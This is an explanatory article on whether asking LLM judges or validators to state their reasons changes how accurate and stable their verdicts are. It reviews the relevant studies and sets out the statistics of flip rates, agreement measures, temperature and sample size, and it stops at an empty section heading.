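# Does asking an LLM validator for reasons make its verdicts more accurate and more stable?

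## What it means to ask a validator for reasons

An LLM validator is a large language model (LLM) that checks a piece of work, such as a summary, a proof, a patch to a program or a chatbot's reply to a customer, and returns a verdict. The verdict might be a label such as "valid" or "invalid", a score, or a preference between two answers. Developers use validators when no fixed rule can check the work and human checkers would be too expensive or too slow. Research papers usually call such a model a "judge" or a "verifier".

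Many developers also ask the validator to state its reasons. They do this partly so that a person can read the reasons and see what went wrong, and partly because they believe the request improves the verdict itself, making it right more often (accuracy) and less likely to change when somebody repeats the check (stability). A validator can become more accurate but less stable, or more stable but less accurate.

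The practice of asking a validator for reasons grew out of work published in 2022 and 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added worked examples with intermediate steps to the prompt (the text a model receives), and the models then wrote out their own steps before answering. This more than doubled the largest models' scores on one benchmark of maths word problems. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) applied the idea to judging. Its model read two replies and picked the less harmful one, either by completing "The answer is:" or by reasoning first after the cue "Let's think step-by-step". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the approach its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge. It found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts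 on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. It also counted the model's explanations among its advantages as a judge.

Asking for reasons is now common advice. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, recommends having the model "think first before deciding an evaluation score, and then discard the reasoning", on the ground that this improves performance, particularly on tasks that need complex judgement. *Model Grading*, which documents the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, also describes putting the reasoning first and the grade last as the default.

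### One check in three formats

Suppose a customer asks a support chatbot for the current interest rate and it answers 5%, but the company's own document puts the rate at 4.5% as of July 2024. The validator must decide whether the document supports the reply. The example comes from *Groundedness detection*, Microsoft's documentation for a commercial service that does this kind of checking. A developer can set up the check in three ways.

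| Format | Request at the end of the prompt | What the output might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | Answer "supported" or "unsupported" and nothing else. | Unsupported. |
| Reasons-first | Compare the reply with the document, then give your verdict on the last line. | The document has 4.5% as of July 2024. The reply has 5%. The two figures differ. Unsupported. |
| Verdict-first | Give your verdict, then explain it. | Unsupported. The reply has 5%, but the document has 4.5%. |

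All three occur in practice. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, used all of them to rate summaries and chat replies, changing only the last lines of the prompt. Microsoft sells its document check with and without explanations. It recommends the plain version for live applications and the explained version for development and debugging, and its *Quickstart* warns that explanations take longer and cost extra. The motive for choosing between the versions is practical, and Microsoft doesn't promise that explanations improve the verdicts.

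"Reasons-first" covers a wide range of requests. The prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) calls for a short explanation comparing two answers, followed by a letter in square brackets. One of the validators tested in *JudgeBench* (2024) writes its own answer to the question, analyses both candidates, and then names the better one. Both outputs can be called reasons, but the second includes an attempt at the task, so a result for one may not apply to the other.

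### Why the order matters

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and whatever it has already written to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Words the model has not yet written cannot affect these probabilities.

A verdict is therefore a choice made at one position in the text. For a yes-or-no check, let $Y$ be the total probability, at that position, of all the tokens that count as "yes", and $N$ the total for those that count as "no". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) defines the probability of a "yes" verdict as the share

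$$p = \frac{Y}{Y + N}$$

If $Y$ is 0.60 and $N$ is 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words, $p$ is 0.75. A user who sees only the word "yes" cannot tell whether $p$ is 0.75 or 0.99.

With verdict-only output, these probabilities depend on the prompt alone. With reasons-first output they depend on the prompt and on the particular reasons the model happened to write. Writing $c$ for the prompt, $r$ for a possible text of reasons and $v$ for the verdict, the overall chance of a verdict is

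$$P(v \mid c) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid c)\,P(v \mid c, r)$$

Chance can therefore affect both the reasons a validator writes and the verdict it gives after them. Repeated runs will agree if nearly every line of reasoning it might write leads to "unsupported". If some lead to one verdict and some to another, the runs will disagree, even when the reasons in each run make its verdict almost certain.

In the verdict-first format, the model writes its explanation after the rating, so the explanation can't influence the rating. Chiang and Lee point out that if the software stopped the model right after the rating, the output would look just like verdict-only output. The request for an explanation can still affect the rating, because it is in the prompt. In their experiments the ratings did change, and mostly moved closer to human ratings. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to explain a rating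 tends to choose one that is easy to explain. The ratings may also have changed simply because any change of wording shifts the model's output probabilities. Results improved on most measures when the researchers just stopped restricting the output to a number, even though the model still mostly replied with only a number. Verdict-first output is useful in experiments because comparing it with verdict-only output separates the effect of the request from the effect of the reasons.

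Models do not always follow the requested format, though. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, told small open models to compare two answers and reply with exactly one character. Three models from the Qwen3 family would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Some software forces a verdict by considering only the allowed verdict tokens at the first position. On the 924 pairs where the model would not have started with a verdict, swapping the order of the two answers reversed the forced verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the model could write before deciding. Nearly all of those reversals happened because the model picked whichever answer came first.

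In the same experiments, models also made the opposite error. On up to 5.5% of the pairs where a model gave its verdict first, it then argued itself into the other verdict. The software determines which of the two counts, and UK AISI's default is to take the last grade in the output. A "verdict-only" result can therefore come from a model that answered directly or from software that cut the model's answer short, and these are different baselines for measuring the effect of asking for reasons.

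### What stated reasons are not

Stated reasons are the text in which a validator explains its verdict, and three other things are easy to mistake for them.

Built-in reasoning is the working that developers train some models to write before any answer. An operator can often limit it or switch it off through a model setting that is separate from the wording of the prompt. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only this setting and kept the content of the prompt the same. One example in the Inspect documentation turns off the grader's built-in reasoning but keeps the default instructions, which ask for reasoning in the output. The distinction matters most for newer models, because a reasoning model with a verdict-only prompt may still write hundreds of words of working before its one-word answer. If the prompt asks for the verdict first and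 the reasons second, the verdict can still depend on reasons in the built-in working, but not on the reasons the model states afterwards.

A rubric is a set of criteria written in advance and included in the prompt. It can tell the validator what to look for without asking it to report what it finds. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) includes a rubric that tells the model to check factual support and compliance with instructions "internally" before choosing. The model then returns a single token, A or B, so any checking it does produces no written findings on which to base the verdict.

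Reasons can also come from outside the validator, such as from a human reviewer's note, another model's critique or a worked solution. When pasted into the prompt, they precede the verdict as the validator's own reasons would, but they may contain information that the validator could not have produced. Even the same model can produce better reasons in a separate session. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve a maths problem and then grade two answers to it, the model often repeated the mistake in those answers. It made fewer grading errors when they had it solve the problem separately, without seeing the answers, and then gave it that solution as a reference.

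### Accurate and stable are different things

Accuracy is how often a validator's verdicts match a label that people have good grounds to trust. Stability is how consistently the verdicts stay the same when they should, for instance when someone repeats the same check or swaps the order of two answers. A validator can be stable but inaccurate. For example, one that always rounds 4.5% up to 5% would wrongly pass the chatbot's reply on every one of a hundred runs.

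Instability is usually easier to notice than inaccuracy because it can be found by repeating the same evaluation, without trusted labels. UK AISI warns that the grades of borderline answers can change from run to run under a provider's usual settings, which leave some randomness in the choice of tokens. Minimizing that randomness reduces the disagreement but does not always remove it.

Stability is easy to measure, but a stable validator is not necessarily accurate. Zheng and colleagues found that adding a few sample judgments to the prompt raised the share of GPT-4's verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they cautioned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". Results from Villuri and colleagues support this caution. They found that reading the verdict from the first token, instead of having the model generate text when it did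 not begin with a verdict, changed how often verdicts reversed when the answers were swapped by as much as 22 percentage points, while accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of their ten test conditions.

### Why reasons might help

One hypothesis is that reasons help by giving the model more computation. A model does a limited amount of work for each token, so a longer answer gives it more steps, each of which can use the results of earlier ones. Wei and colleagues tested part of this idea on maths problems. They had the model replace its reasoning with a row of dots, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed, and it performed about as well as it had without any reasoning. This suggests that extra tokens help only when they contain useful steps. Reasoning placed after the answer did no better than the dots, which fits the account of token order above but is hard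 to reconcile with Chiang and Lee's finding that verdict-first ratings improved. The difference in tasks may explain this, since a change of wording may affect a rating of a summary's coherence more easily than the answer to a maths problem.

The benefit should also depend on how many steps the check takes. Wei and colleagues saw little gain, or even a loss, on single-step problems. Comparing 5% with 4.5% is close to a single step, whereas checking a proof takes more.

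Asking for reasons may also make the criteria explicit. A validator that has just written down what "coherent" means may stick to that meaning when it picks a score. Chiang and Lee saw something similar when they tested a published prompt for rating fluency whose criteria and scale differed from those the human raters had used. When the model gave reasons first, its ratings were further from the human ones, probably, they thought, because it was following the criteria in the prompt. If so, asking for reasons makes a validator follow its rubric more closely, which helps only to the extent that the rubric is good.

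Asking for reasons might also focus the validator on the evidence. A validator that copies "4.5% as of July 2024" from a long document has the decisive figure right next to where it writes the verdict. LangChain, a widely used programming library, includes a ready-made grading prompt called *cot_template* that calls for step-by-step reasoning and a mark "based on the context" supplied. This could also make verdicts more stable, if focusing on the same evidence leads each run to the same verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) provides some support for this, reporting that verdicts became less consistent once the prompt no longer asked for an explanation.

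### Why reasons might hurt

The model writes its reasons one token at a time, so an early sentence shapes everything after it. If the first line happens to be "The reply agrees with the document", the remaining lines and the verdict will probably follow from it. Bai and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning usually named the preferred option and so committed the model to it, leaving verdict probabilities close to 0 or 1. This matters only when the early line is wrong, because the probabilities then no longer show a doubt they would otherwise have shown. One of LangChain's prompts, for grading database queries, seems designed to prevent this. It requires the model to explain the similarities and differences first, without stating the final answer in that explanation.

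The other worry is that the validator's reasons may simply justify a first impression, making the verdict more persuasive but no more accurate. People are open to such persuasion. When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert the model's judgment. The experts found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can help people judge better. That may be right, but without an independent record of which answer was better, we can't tell from these figures whether the model was correct or just persuasive. A similar concern explains some designs that ask for the verdict first. In *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a system for analysing mobile network security, the validator gives four scores and then a short rationale, with the stated aim of keeping the rationale from influencing the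 scores.

These hypotheses lead to different predictions. If the benefit comes from working through the problem at greater length, stated reasons should help most on checks with many steps, and help less once built-in reasoning is on. If it comes from explicit criteria, a good rubric should provide much of the same benefit even with a one-word verdict. If the model commits to an answer early, repeated runs should contradict each other, each with great confidence. If reasons only defend a first impression, the verdict should rarely differ from the one the model would have given without them. Rewriting the reasons before the model reaches its verdict should then have little effect on that verdict.

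## How accuracy and stability are measured, and how many items and repeats are needed

Asking for reasons may change a validator's accuracy or stability by only a few percentage points. A test with few items or repeats can miss a change that small, or show one by chance. A badly chosen measure can hide a much larger change.

### Accuracy and its two kinds of error

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match trusted labels, counts passing a faulty item and flagging an acceptable one as equally bad. Two other rates keep these errors apart:

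$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{faulty items flagged}}{\text{all faulty items}} \qquad \text{true negative rate} = \frac{\text{acceptable items passed}}{\text{all acceptable items}}$$

The false positive rate is one minus the true negative rate.

The distinction matters because most of the work that validators check is acceptable. If 7.5% of items are faulty, a validator that approves everything is 92.5% accurate and perfectly stable, yet it catches none of the faulty items.

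The 7.5% is a real figure. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had language models write comments to help school pupils fix 366 faulty Python programs. Human experts labelled nearly 6,000 comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% of them invalid. Fourteen models then checked the comments. Most of them passed over 96% of the valid comments but typically flagged under 25% of the invalid ones. (Jain and colleagues count a valid comment as the positive case, so what they call the true negative rate is the true positive rate defined above.)

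The table shows how these rates affect overall accuracy when 7.5% of items are faulty. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

| Validator | Acceptable items passed | Faulty items flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| Passes 96%, flags 25% | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 68.7% |

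Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more of the invalid comments than any other model Jain and colleagues tested, but it had the lowest accuracy. Choosing a validator by accuracy would therefore mean picking one that misses more invalid comments.

The prompt in this experiment told each validator to write an analysis of every comment before classifying it. The models still passed most of the faults. They might have passed even more without giving reasons, but the experiment had no verdict-only version for comparison.

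A validator that misses most faults also hides changes in the quality of the work it checks. If a share $g$ of the items is acceptable, the share the validator approves is

$$g \times \text{TNR} + (1-g)\times(1-\text{TPR})$$

where TNR and TPR are the true negative and true positive rates. With a TNR of 96% and a TPR of 25%, the validator approves 94.4% of items when 92.5% are acceptable, and 91.8% when only 80% are. Quality has fallen by 12.5 points and the dashboard shows a drop of 2.6.

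A validator can also catch more faults just by flagging more items, faulty or not, so some studies compare the share of faults caught at a fixed false positive rate.

### Agreement with human scores

When the labels are human scores, papers usually report a correlation, which is 1 if the validator's scores rise exactly in line with the human ones and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. If people give four summaries 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the validator gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though each of the validator's scores is one point too low.

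Models whose scores correlate about equally well with human scores can still differ widely in how harshly they grade. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Every model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model scored essays 30 points higher than the human graders on average, and the harshest scored them 189 points lower. With a fixed pass mark, many of the essays would pass or fail depending on which model scored them.

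Some agreement with human labels is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items to which the validator and the humans gave the same label, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by luck alone, given how often each side uses each label. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated agreement and kappa for 21 models. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 84.8% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.489. Chance agreement can explain only part of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to it. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), 84.8% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The 84.8% leaves out comparisons that people had labelled as ties, and disagreements over ties probably explain much of the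 remaining gap.

### Stability

The flip rate is the share of repeated runs on one item that disagree with the most common verdict. If $N$ runs include $n_{\max}$ with the most common verdict,

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{n_{\max}}{N}$$

If a validator checks the chatbot's interest-rate reply 50 times and returns "unsupported" 43 times, the flip rate is 14%.

Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable. If the validator's verdict on an item is equally likely to go either way, three runs can show a flip rate of only 0% or 33%, and the average over many such items is 25%. With 50 runs the average is about 44%, much nearer the true 50%. Agreement among three runs is also weak evidence of stability, because an item with a true flip rate of 10% still produces three identical verdicts 73% of the time.

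Test-retest agreement is the share of items that receive the same verdict on two runs. It doesn't depend on the number of runs in this way, but it makes the same validator look less stable than the flip rate does. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of $f$, two runs disagree with probability $2f(1-f)$, so a 10% flip rate means 18% disagreement.

Raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy when one verdict dominates. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, therefore used Krippendorff's alpha:

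$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the disagreement between runs and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled at random. Suppose two runs disagree on 10% of items. If half of the verdicts are "valid", shuffling would give 50% disagreement, and alpha is $1 - 0.10/0.50 = 0.80$, the usual threshold for good agreement. If 95% of the verdicts are "valid", shuffling would give 9.5% disagreement, and alpha is about $-0.05$, slightly worse than chance. Alpha is undefined if a validator approves everything, because $D_o$ and $D_e$ are then both zero. For scores, researchers can weight each disagreement by its size, so that a 4 versus a 5 counts less than a 1 versus a 5.

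In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured both stability and agreement with people. Two small models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, without giving reasons. Llama-3-8B returned the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. The nine human scorers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the models' low correlations. Llama-3-8B consistently scored answers too high, by 23 points.

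### How many items a comparison needs

The most efficient way to test the effect of reasons is to run both formats on the same items and look only at the items where the results differ. Let $b$ be the share of items on which the verdict-only format was wrong and the reasons-first format was right, and $c$ the share on which the reverse happened. The gain in accuracy is $b - c$. With $n$ items, its standard error is

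$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain.

If asking for reasons corrects 8% of the verdicts in a test and makes another 5% wrong, measured accuracy rises by 3 points. With 600 items, the standard error is 1.47 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 5.9 points. With 100 items, the interval runs from about −4 to 10 points, so the same result would be compatible with a meaningful drop in accuracy.

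Even 600 items is on the low side. If the true gain is 3 points, the interval would exclude zero in only slightly more than half of experiments that size. Raising that share to 80% takes about 1,100 items. Using separate items for each format would make the estimate less precise. With 600 items per format and accuracies of 80% and 83%, the interval for the same 3-point gain is about −1.4 to 7.4 points.

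More items are needed when faults are rare. At a 7.5% fault rate, 600 items include only 45 faulty ones. If the validator flags a quarter of those, the 95% interval for its true positive rate is roughly 12% to 38%, which is too wide to detect any plausible effect of reasons. An experimenter who wants 300 faulty items must either label 4,000 naturally occurring items or add faulty ones deliberately. Adding them changes the overall accuracy, but the true positive and true negative rates still apply to ordinary use if the added faults resemble natural ones.

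Estimating correlations also takes large samples. With 300 answers, Tiwari's 95% intervals were 0.145 to 0.405 for one model and 0.178 to 0.491 for the other. These overlap so much that the ranking of the two models could easily be due to chance.

### Why more repeats do not replace more items

Researchers can run a validator many times for little money, whereas labels are expensive, so it is tempting to take 100 labelled items and run each of them ten times. The gain from reasons varies for two reasons, however. Reasons help on some items and hurt on others, and on any one item the verdicts vary from run to run. If $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$ are the variances from these two sources, the variance of the estimated gain with $n$ items and $k$ runs per format is

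$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{k}\right)$$

Repeats reduce only the second term. If the two sources contribute equally in the example above, ten runs on each of 100 items would narrow the interval from about ±7.0 points to ±5.2, and unlimited runs would narrow it only to ±5.0. Using the same 1,000 calls per format on 1,000 different items, once each, would narrow it to ±2.2.

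Repeating the same prompt shows how often verdicts change by chance, which adding items cannot show. A verdict that changes when the validator is asked for reasons might have changed anyway. On items with a 10% flip rate, two runs of the same verdict-only prompt would disagree 18% of the time, more than the 13% of verdicts that changed between formats in the example. Random flips tend to cancel out in the net gain, but they inflate both the 8% of verdicts corrected and the 5% made wrong. Before crediting reasons with the 8%, an experimenter should check how many verdicts a second verdict-only run would have corrected.

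### What repeated-run studies have found

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used unusually many repeats on a small number of items. For each of 29 tasks, from coding to ethics, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers 50 times at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens). The mean flip rate was 13.6%. The medians were much lower, at 4% and 6% for the two models, because a minority of tasks caused most of the flips. For each model, 28% of the tasks had flip rates above 20%. The highest was 56%, which is possible only because the models could also declare a tie.

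Two features of the design raise these figures. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some flips come from a preference for one position. GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 tasks.

Yagubyan also asked how many runs a majority vote needs to match the majority of all 50. One run matched it 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90%, and 11 runs 95%. If every task had the average flip rate of 13.6%, three runs would already match about 95% of the time. More are needed because a few tasks are close to a coin toss. With a flip rate of 40% and two possible verdicts, even 11 runs pick the more common verdict only about 75% of the time. For the 15 least stable tasks, 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%. It therefore makes sense to start with a few runs per item and add more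 only where they disagree, which is close to what Yagubyan recommends.

The reference verdict is the model's own majority verdict over 50 runs. Yagubyan calls departures from it "incorrect", but the experiment had no human labels, and the majority can be wrong.

Haldar and Hockenmaier used fewer runs and far more items. They had three open models check over 5,000 summaries for factual errors, three times each. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. All three models were less stable when comparing chatbot replies. Qwen 3, the most stable, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of comparisons.

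The summaries had human labels, so Haldar and Hockenmaier could also check whether voting improves accuracy. Taking the majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy slightly, from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3 and from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1.

Norman and colleagues measured test-retest reliability for 16 of their models, with three to five runs per item at a temperature of 0, the least random setting. The average alpha was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, whose items have an objectively correct answer. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable model on both, at 0.99 and 0.98, but it was also one of the worst validators. On JudgeBench, swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 36.7% of items, and its kappa against the correct labels was 0.289. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly as repeatable on JudgeBench, with an alpha of 0.97, but its kappa was much higher, at 0.875.

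Sunkavalli's essay study is the most informative about where variation comes from. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, and each of the 12 models scored every essay three times. The analysis then divided the variance in the ENEM scores between its sources:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 56.7% |
| Overall harshness or leniency of each model | 16.7% |
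| A model's reaction to a particular essay | 14.3% |
| Repeated runs of the same model on the same essay | 7.8% |
| Essay topic, and models' reactions to topics | 4.5% |

Scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 43 points out of 1,000. Averaging ten runs would cut that to about 14, but it would not reduce the models' harshness or their tendency to score particular essays unusually high or low, both of which contribute more variation. Sunkavalli found that one or two runs were enough to make each model's scores repeatable. In a second collection of essays, in English, the scores still had larger errors than a second trained human's on three of the four sets tested. Adjusting each model's average to match 100 human-scored essays helped much more than repeats could, cutting the typical error on the ENEM essays from 191 points to 160.

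This fits with Haldar and Hockenmaier's small gain from voting. Voting removes random error, so it improves accuracy on items where the validator is usually right. It cannot fix an error that the validator makes on most runs, and it makes such an error look more certain. Voting across different models also helps little if they share a weakness. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote of all 14 validators flagged only 19.2% of the invalid comments, and more than a quarter of those comments were flagged by none of the models.

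### Temperature as a source of instability

Before a model chooses a token, it gives each candidate a raw score, $a_i$. The software turns these scores into probabilities using the temperature $T$:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{a_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}$$

The leading candidate's advantage grows as the temperature falls. Suppose a validator would answer "yes" with probability 0.75 and "no" with 0.25 at a temperature of 1. The probability of "yes" rises to 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5, falls to 0.63 at 2, and approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. The order of the candidates never changes, so in a verdict-only check, lowering the temperature makes the favoured verdict come up more often, whether or not it is right.

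With reasons first, the same setting also affects every word of the reasons, so runs have more places to diverge.

Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the two formats at six temperatures, with 500 items and ten runs of each. They measured consistency as the share of successive runs that gave the same verdict. These are the results for one model, Gemma 3 27B, scoring replies from MT-Bench one at a time:

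| Temperature | Verdict-only: consistency | Verdict-only: agreement with people | Reasons-first: consistency | Reasons-first: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 3.0 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Consistency falls steeply as the temperature rises, but agreement with people changes little. The reasons-first format was less consistent than the verdict-only format in all 36 combinations of temperature, model, dataset and judging method that Li and colleagues tabulate. At a temperature of 1, it was less consistent by 2 to 11 points.

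That is direct evidence against the belief that reasons stabilise verdicts, with two complications. First, the other main model, Qwen3-Next-80B, often failed to produce a usable verdict after its reasons, in up to 28% of runs in one condition at temperature 1. Gemma had no such failures at that temperature, but its consistency still fell. Second, the request for reasons was not the only difference between the prompts for comparing two answers. The reasons-first version also listed criteria, such as depth and creativity, that the verdict-only version left out.

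Lowering the temperature reduces run-to-run variation, but the size of the reduction depends on the model. In Sunkavalli's study, lowering it from 0.7 to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated runs and moved average harshness by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. When Yagubyan lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The variation that remains at temperature 0 probably comes from small differences in how a provider's computers carry out the calculation.

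A temperature of 0 makes verdicts repeatable, but that doesn't mean everyone should use it. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, argued early on that perfect repeatability at this setting is only "fixed randomness". The validator returns the same draw every time, which hides how easily it could have returned a different one. They had three small models choose the best of five answers to 55 questions, 100 times each, and measured reliability with McDonald's omega, a statistic from psychological testing that estimates how much of the variation in repeated measurements reflects a common underlying judgment. Omega was exactly 1 at a temperature of 0 and between 0.42 and 0.80 at the other settings. The individual values are hard to interpret because omega suits numerical scores and these verdicts were letters. For one model, omega also rose with temperature on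 some tasks. But the argument doesn't depend on these values. If an item has a "yes" probability of 0.55, a temperature near zero produces the same verdict every time and hides the uncertainty.

A temperature of 0 also rules out voting. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that accuracy without random sampling was at most 0.7 points lower than in an average single sampled run, a difference too small to mean much for the least stable model. But it was 1.4 to 3.0 points lower than with a majority vote of three sampled runs.

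### A fair test of reasons

Most of these studies measure how stable validators are without varying whether they give reasons. Norman and colleagues used one prompt template and limited or switched off built-in reasoning where they could. Sunkavalli asked for scores in a compact format and capped the output at 100 tokens, which leaves little room for an explanation. Yagubyan tried a second prompt with step-by-step instructions, and verdicts were generally less stable with it. However, that test covered only ten questions, and the rest of the prompt's wording changed too.

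Haldar and Hockenmaier tested, on their summaries, the effect of adding an instruction to think step by step to a prompt that otherwise asked for a single number. For all three models, alpha fell by 0.015 or less and balanced accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Two of the three are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning without being asked, so only Llama 3.1, the least accurate of the three, offers a clean comparison.

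Tiwari's score-only validators repeated their verdicts exactly over 90% of the time, while Qwen 3 did so only 61.3% of the time on chatbot replies. The models and tasks were different, so comparing these results across studies can't show whether asking for reasons affects stability.

A fair test compares verdicts given with and without reasons, using the same items, model, built-in reasoning setting, and decoding settings such as temperature. The prompts should share their criteria and differ only in whether they ask for reasons. The output limit should leave enough room for the model to finish its reasons and reach a verdict. The experimenter also needs to decide in advance how to count outputs with no usable verdict. Dropping them makes a format that fails on difficult items look more accurate than it is, while counting them as errors mixes formatting problems with bad judgment.

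Each format also needs several runs per item, so that the experimenter can compare how often verdicts change between formats with how often they change between runs of the same format. Accuracy and stability need separate figures, with accuracy split into faults caught and acceptable items wrongly flagged.

The results should also be broken down by task, because an average can hide opposite effects. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate was 32% on reasoning tasks and under 5% on knowledge questions, and asking for reasons could easily help with one and harm the other. Breaking down the results requires more items. If 600 items are split evenly across six kinds of task, each has only 100, and the interval around a 3-point gain is again −4 to 10 points.

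## Experiments that add or remove the request for reasons

Chiang and Lee ran one of the earliest controlled comparisons in 2023. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rate two collections of text that people had already rated separately on four qualities each, such as coherence. SummEval contains 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles, and Topical-Chat contains 360 replies to 60 conversations.

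Chiang and Lee kept the task description and criteria the same and changed only the final request. One version demanded a score and nothing else. A "free text" version asked how good the text was on a given scale and set no limit on the form of the answer. The other two were verdict-first and reasons-first. ChatGPT rated every text 20 times at a temperature of 1, and Chiang and Lee averaged the 20 ratings before comparing them with the human ones. These are the correlations for SummEval, where "consistency" means factual agreement with the article:

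| Output requested | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.35 |
| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.43 |
| Verdict-first | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.50 |
| Reasons-first | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.52 |

Asking for reasons before the score gave the highest average correlation, but most of its advantage over the score-only prompt can't have come from the reasons. About half of the gain appeared when the prompt allowed free text, though ChatGPT still mostly replied with a bare number. Another third appeared when the prompt asked for the score first and the explanation second, too late to affect the score. Moving the reasons before the score added less than 0.03 to the average correlation, and it lowered the correlation for relevance.

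On Topical-Chat, the average correlation was 0.44 with score only, 0.54 with free text and 0.54 with verdict-first, so asking for an explanation brought no improvement beyond that from lifting the score-only restriction. Reasons-first averaged 0.60, but that figure is doubtful. Chiang and Lee calculated the correlations in two ways, once across the whole collection and once within each conversation. The two methods give different results for every other format, but the paper prints the same four values for reasons-first under both, so one set is probably a copying error.

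Chiang and Lee suggest that the model gives ratings it can easily explain. That could account for the difference between free text and verdict-first on SummEval, but not for the gain from free text itself, since that prompt never asked for an explanation. A simpler possibility is that "score only" was a poor prompt for this model. If so, any experiment that uses it as the baseline exaggerates the value of reasons.

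Chiang and Lee also checked whether the results held at other temperatures and with other wording. As a baseline, they used a stronger score-only prompt from an earlier method, G-Eval, which includes evaluation steps that the model wrote in advance. The baseline's average correlation on SummEval fell from 0.39 at a temperature of 1 to 0.29 at 0.3. Verdict-first barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.49. Reasons-first fell from 0.52 to 0.45, a drop of 0.07 compared with the baseline's 0.10, although Chiang and Lee describe both formats that ask for reasons as robust. The lower-temperature runs used five samples per text instead of 20, which may have contributed to the drops.

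The difference was clearer when the prompt's wording changed. Chiang and Lee added an instruction at the start of the prompt, telling the model either to behave like a human annotator or to be helpful, honest and harmless. Agreement with human ratings fell to 0.29 and 0.28 for the baseline, but only to 0.50 and 0.49 when the model gave reasons first. This is evidence that explained ratings keep more of their agreement with people when irrelevant wording changes. It doesn't show that a single explained rating is more repeatable, because Chiang and Lee averaged five ratings per text, which hides how much individual ratings vary.

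### Reasons before or after the verdict

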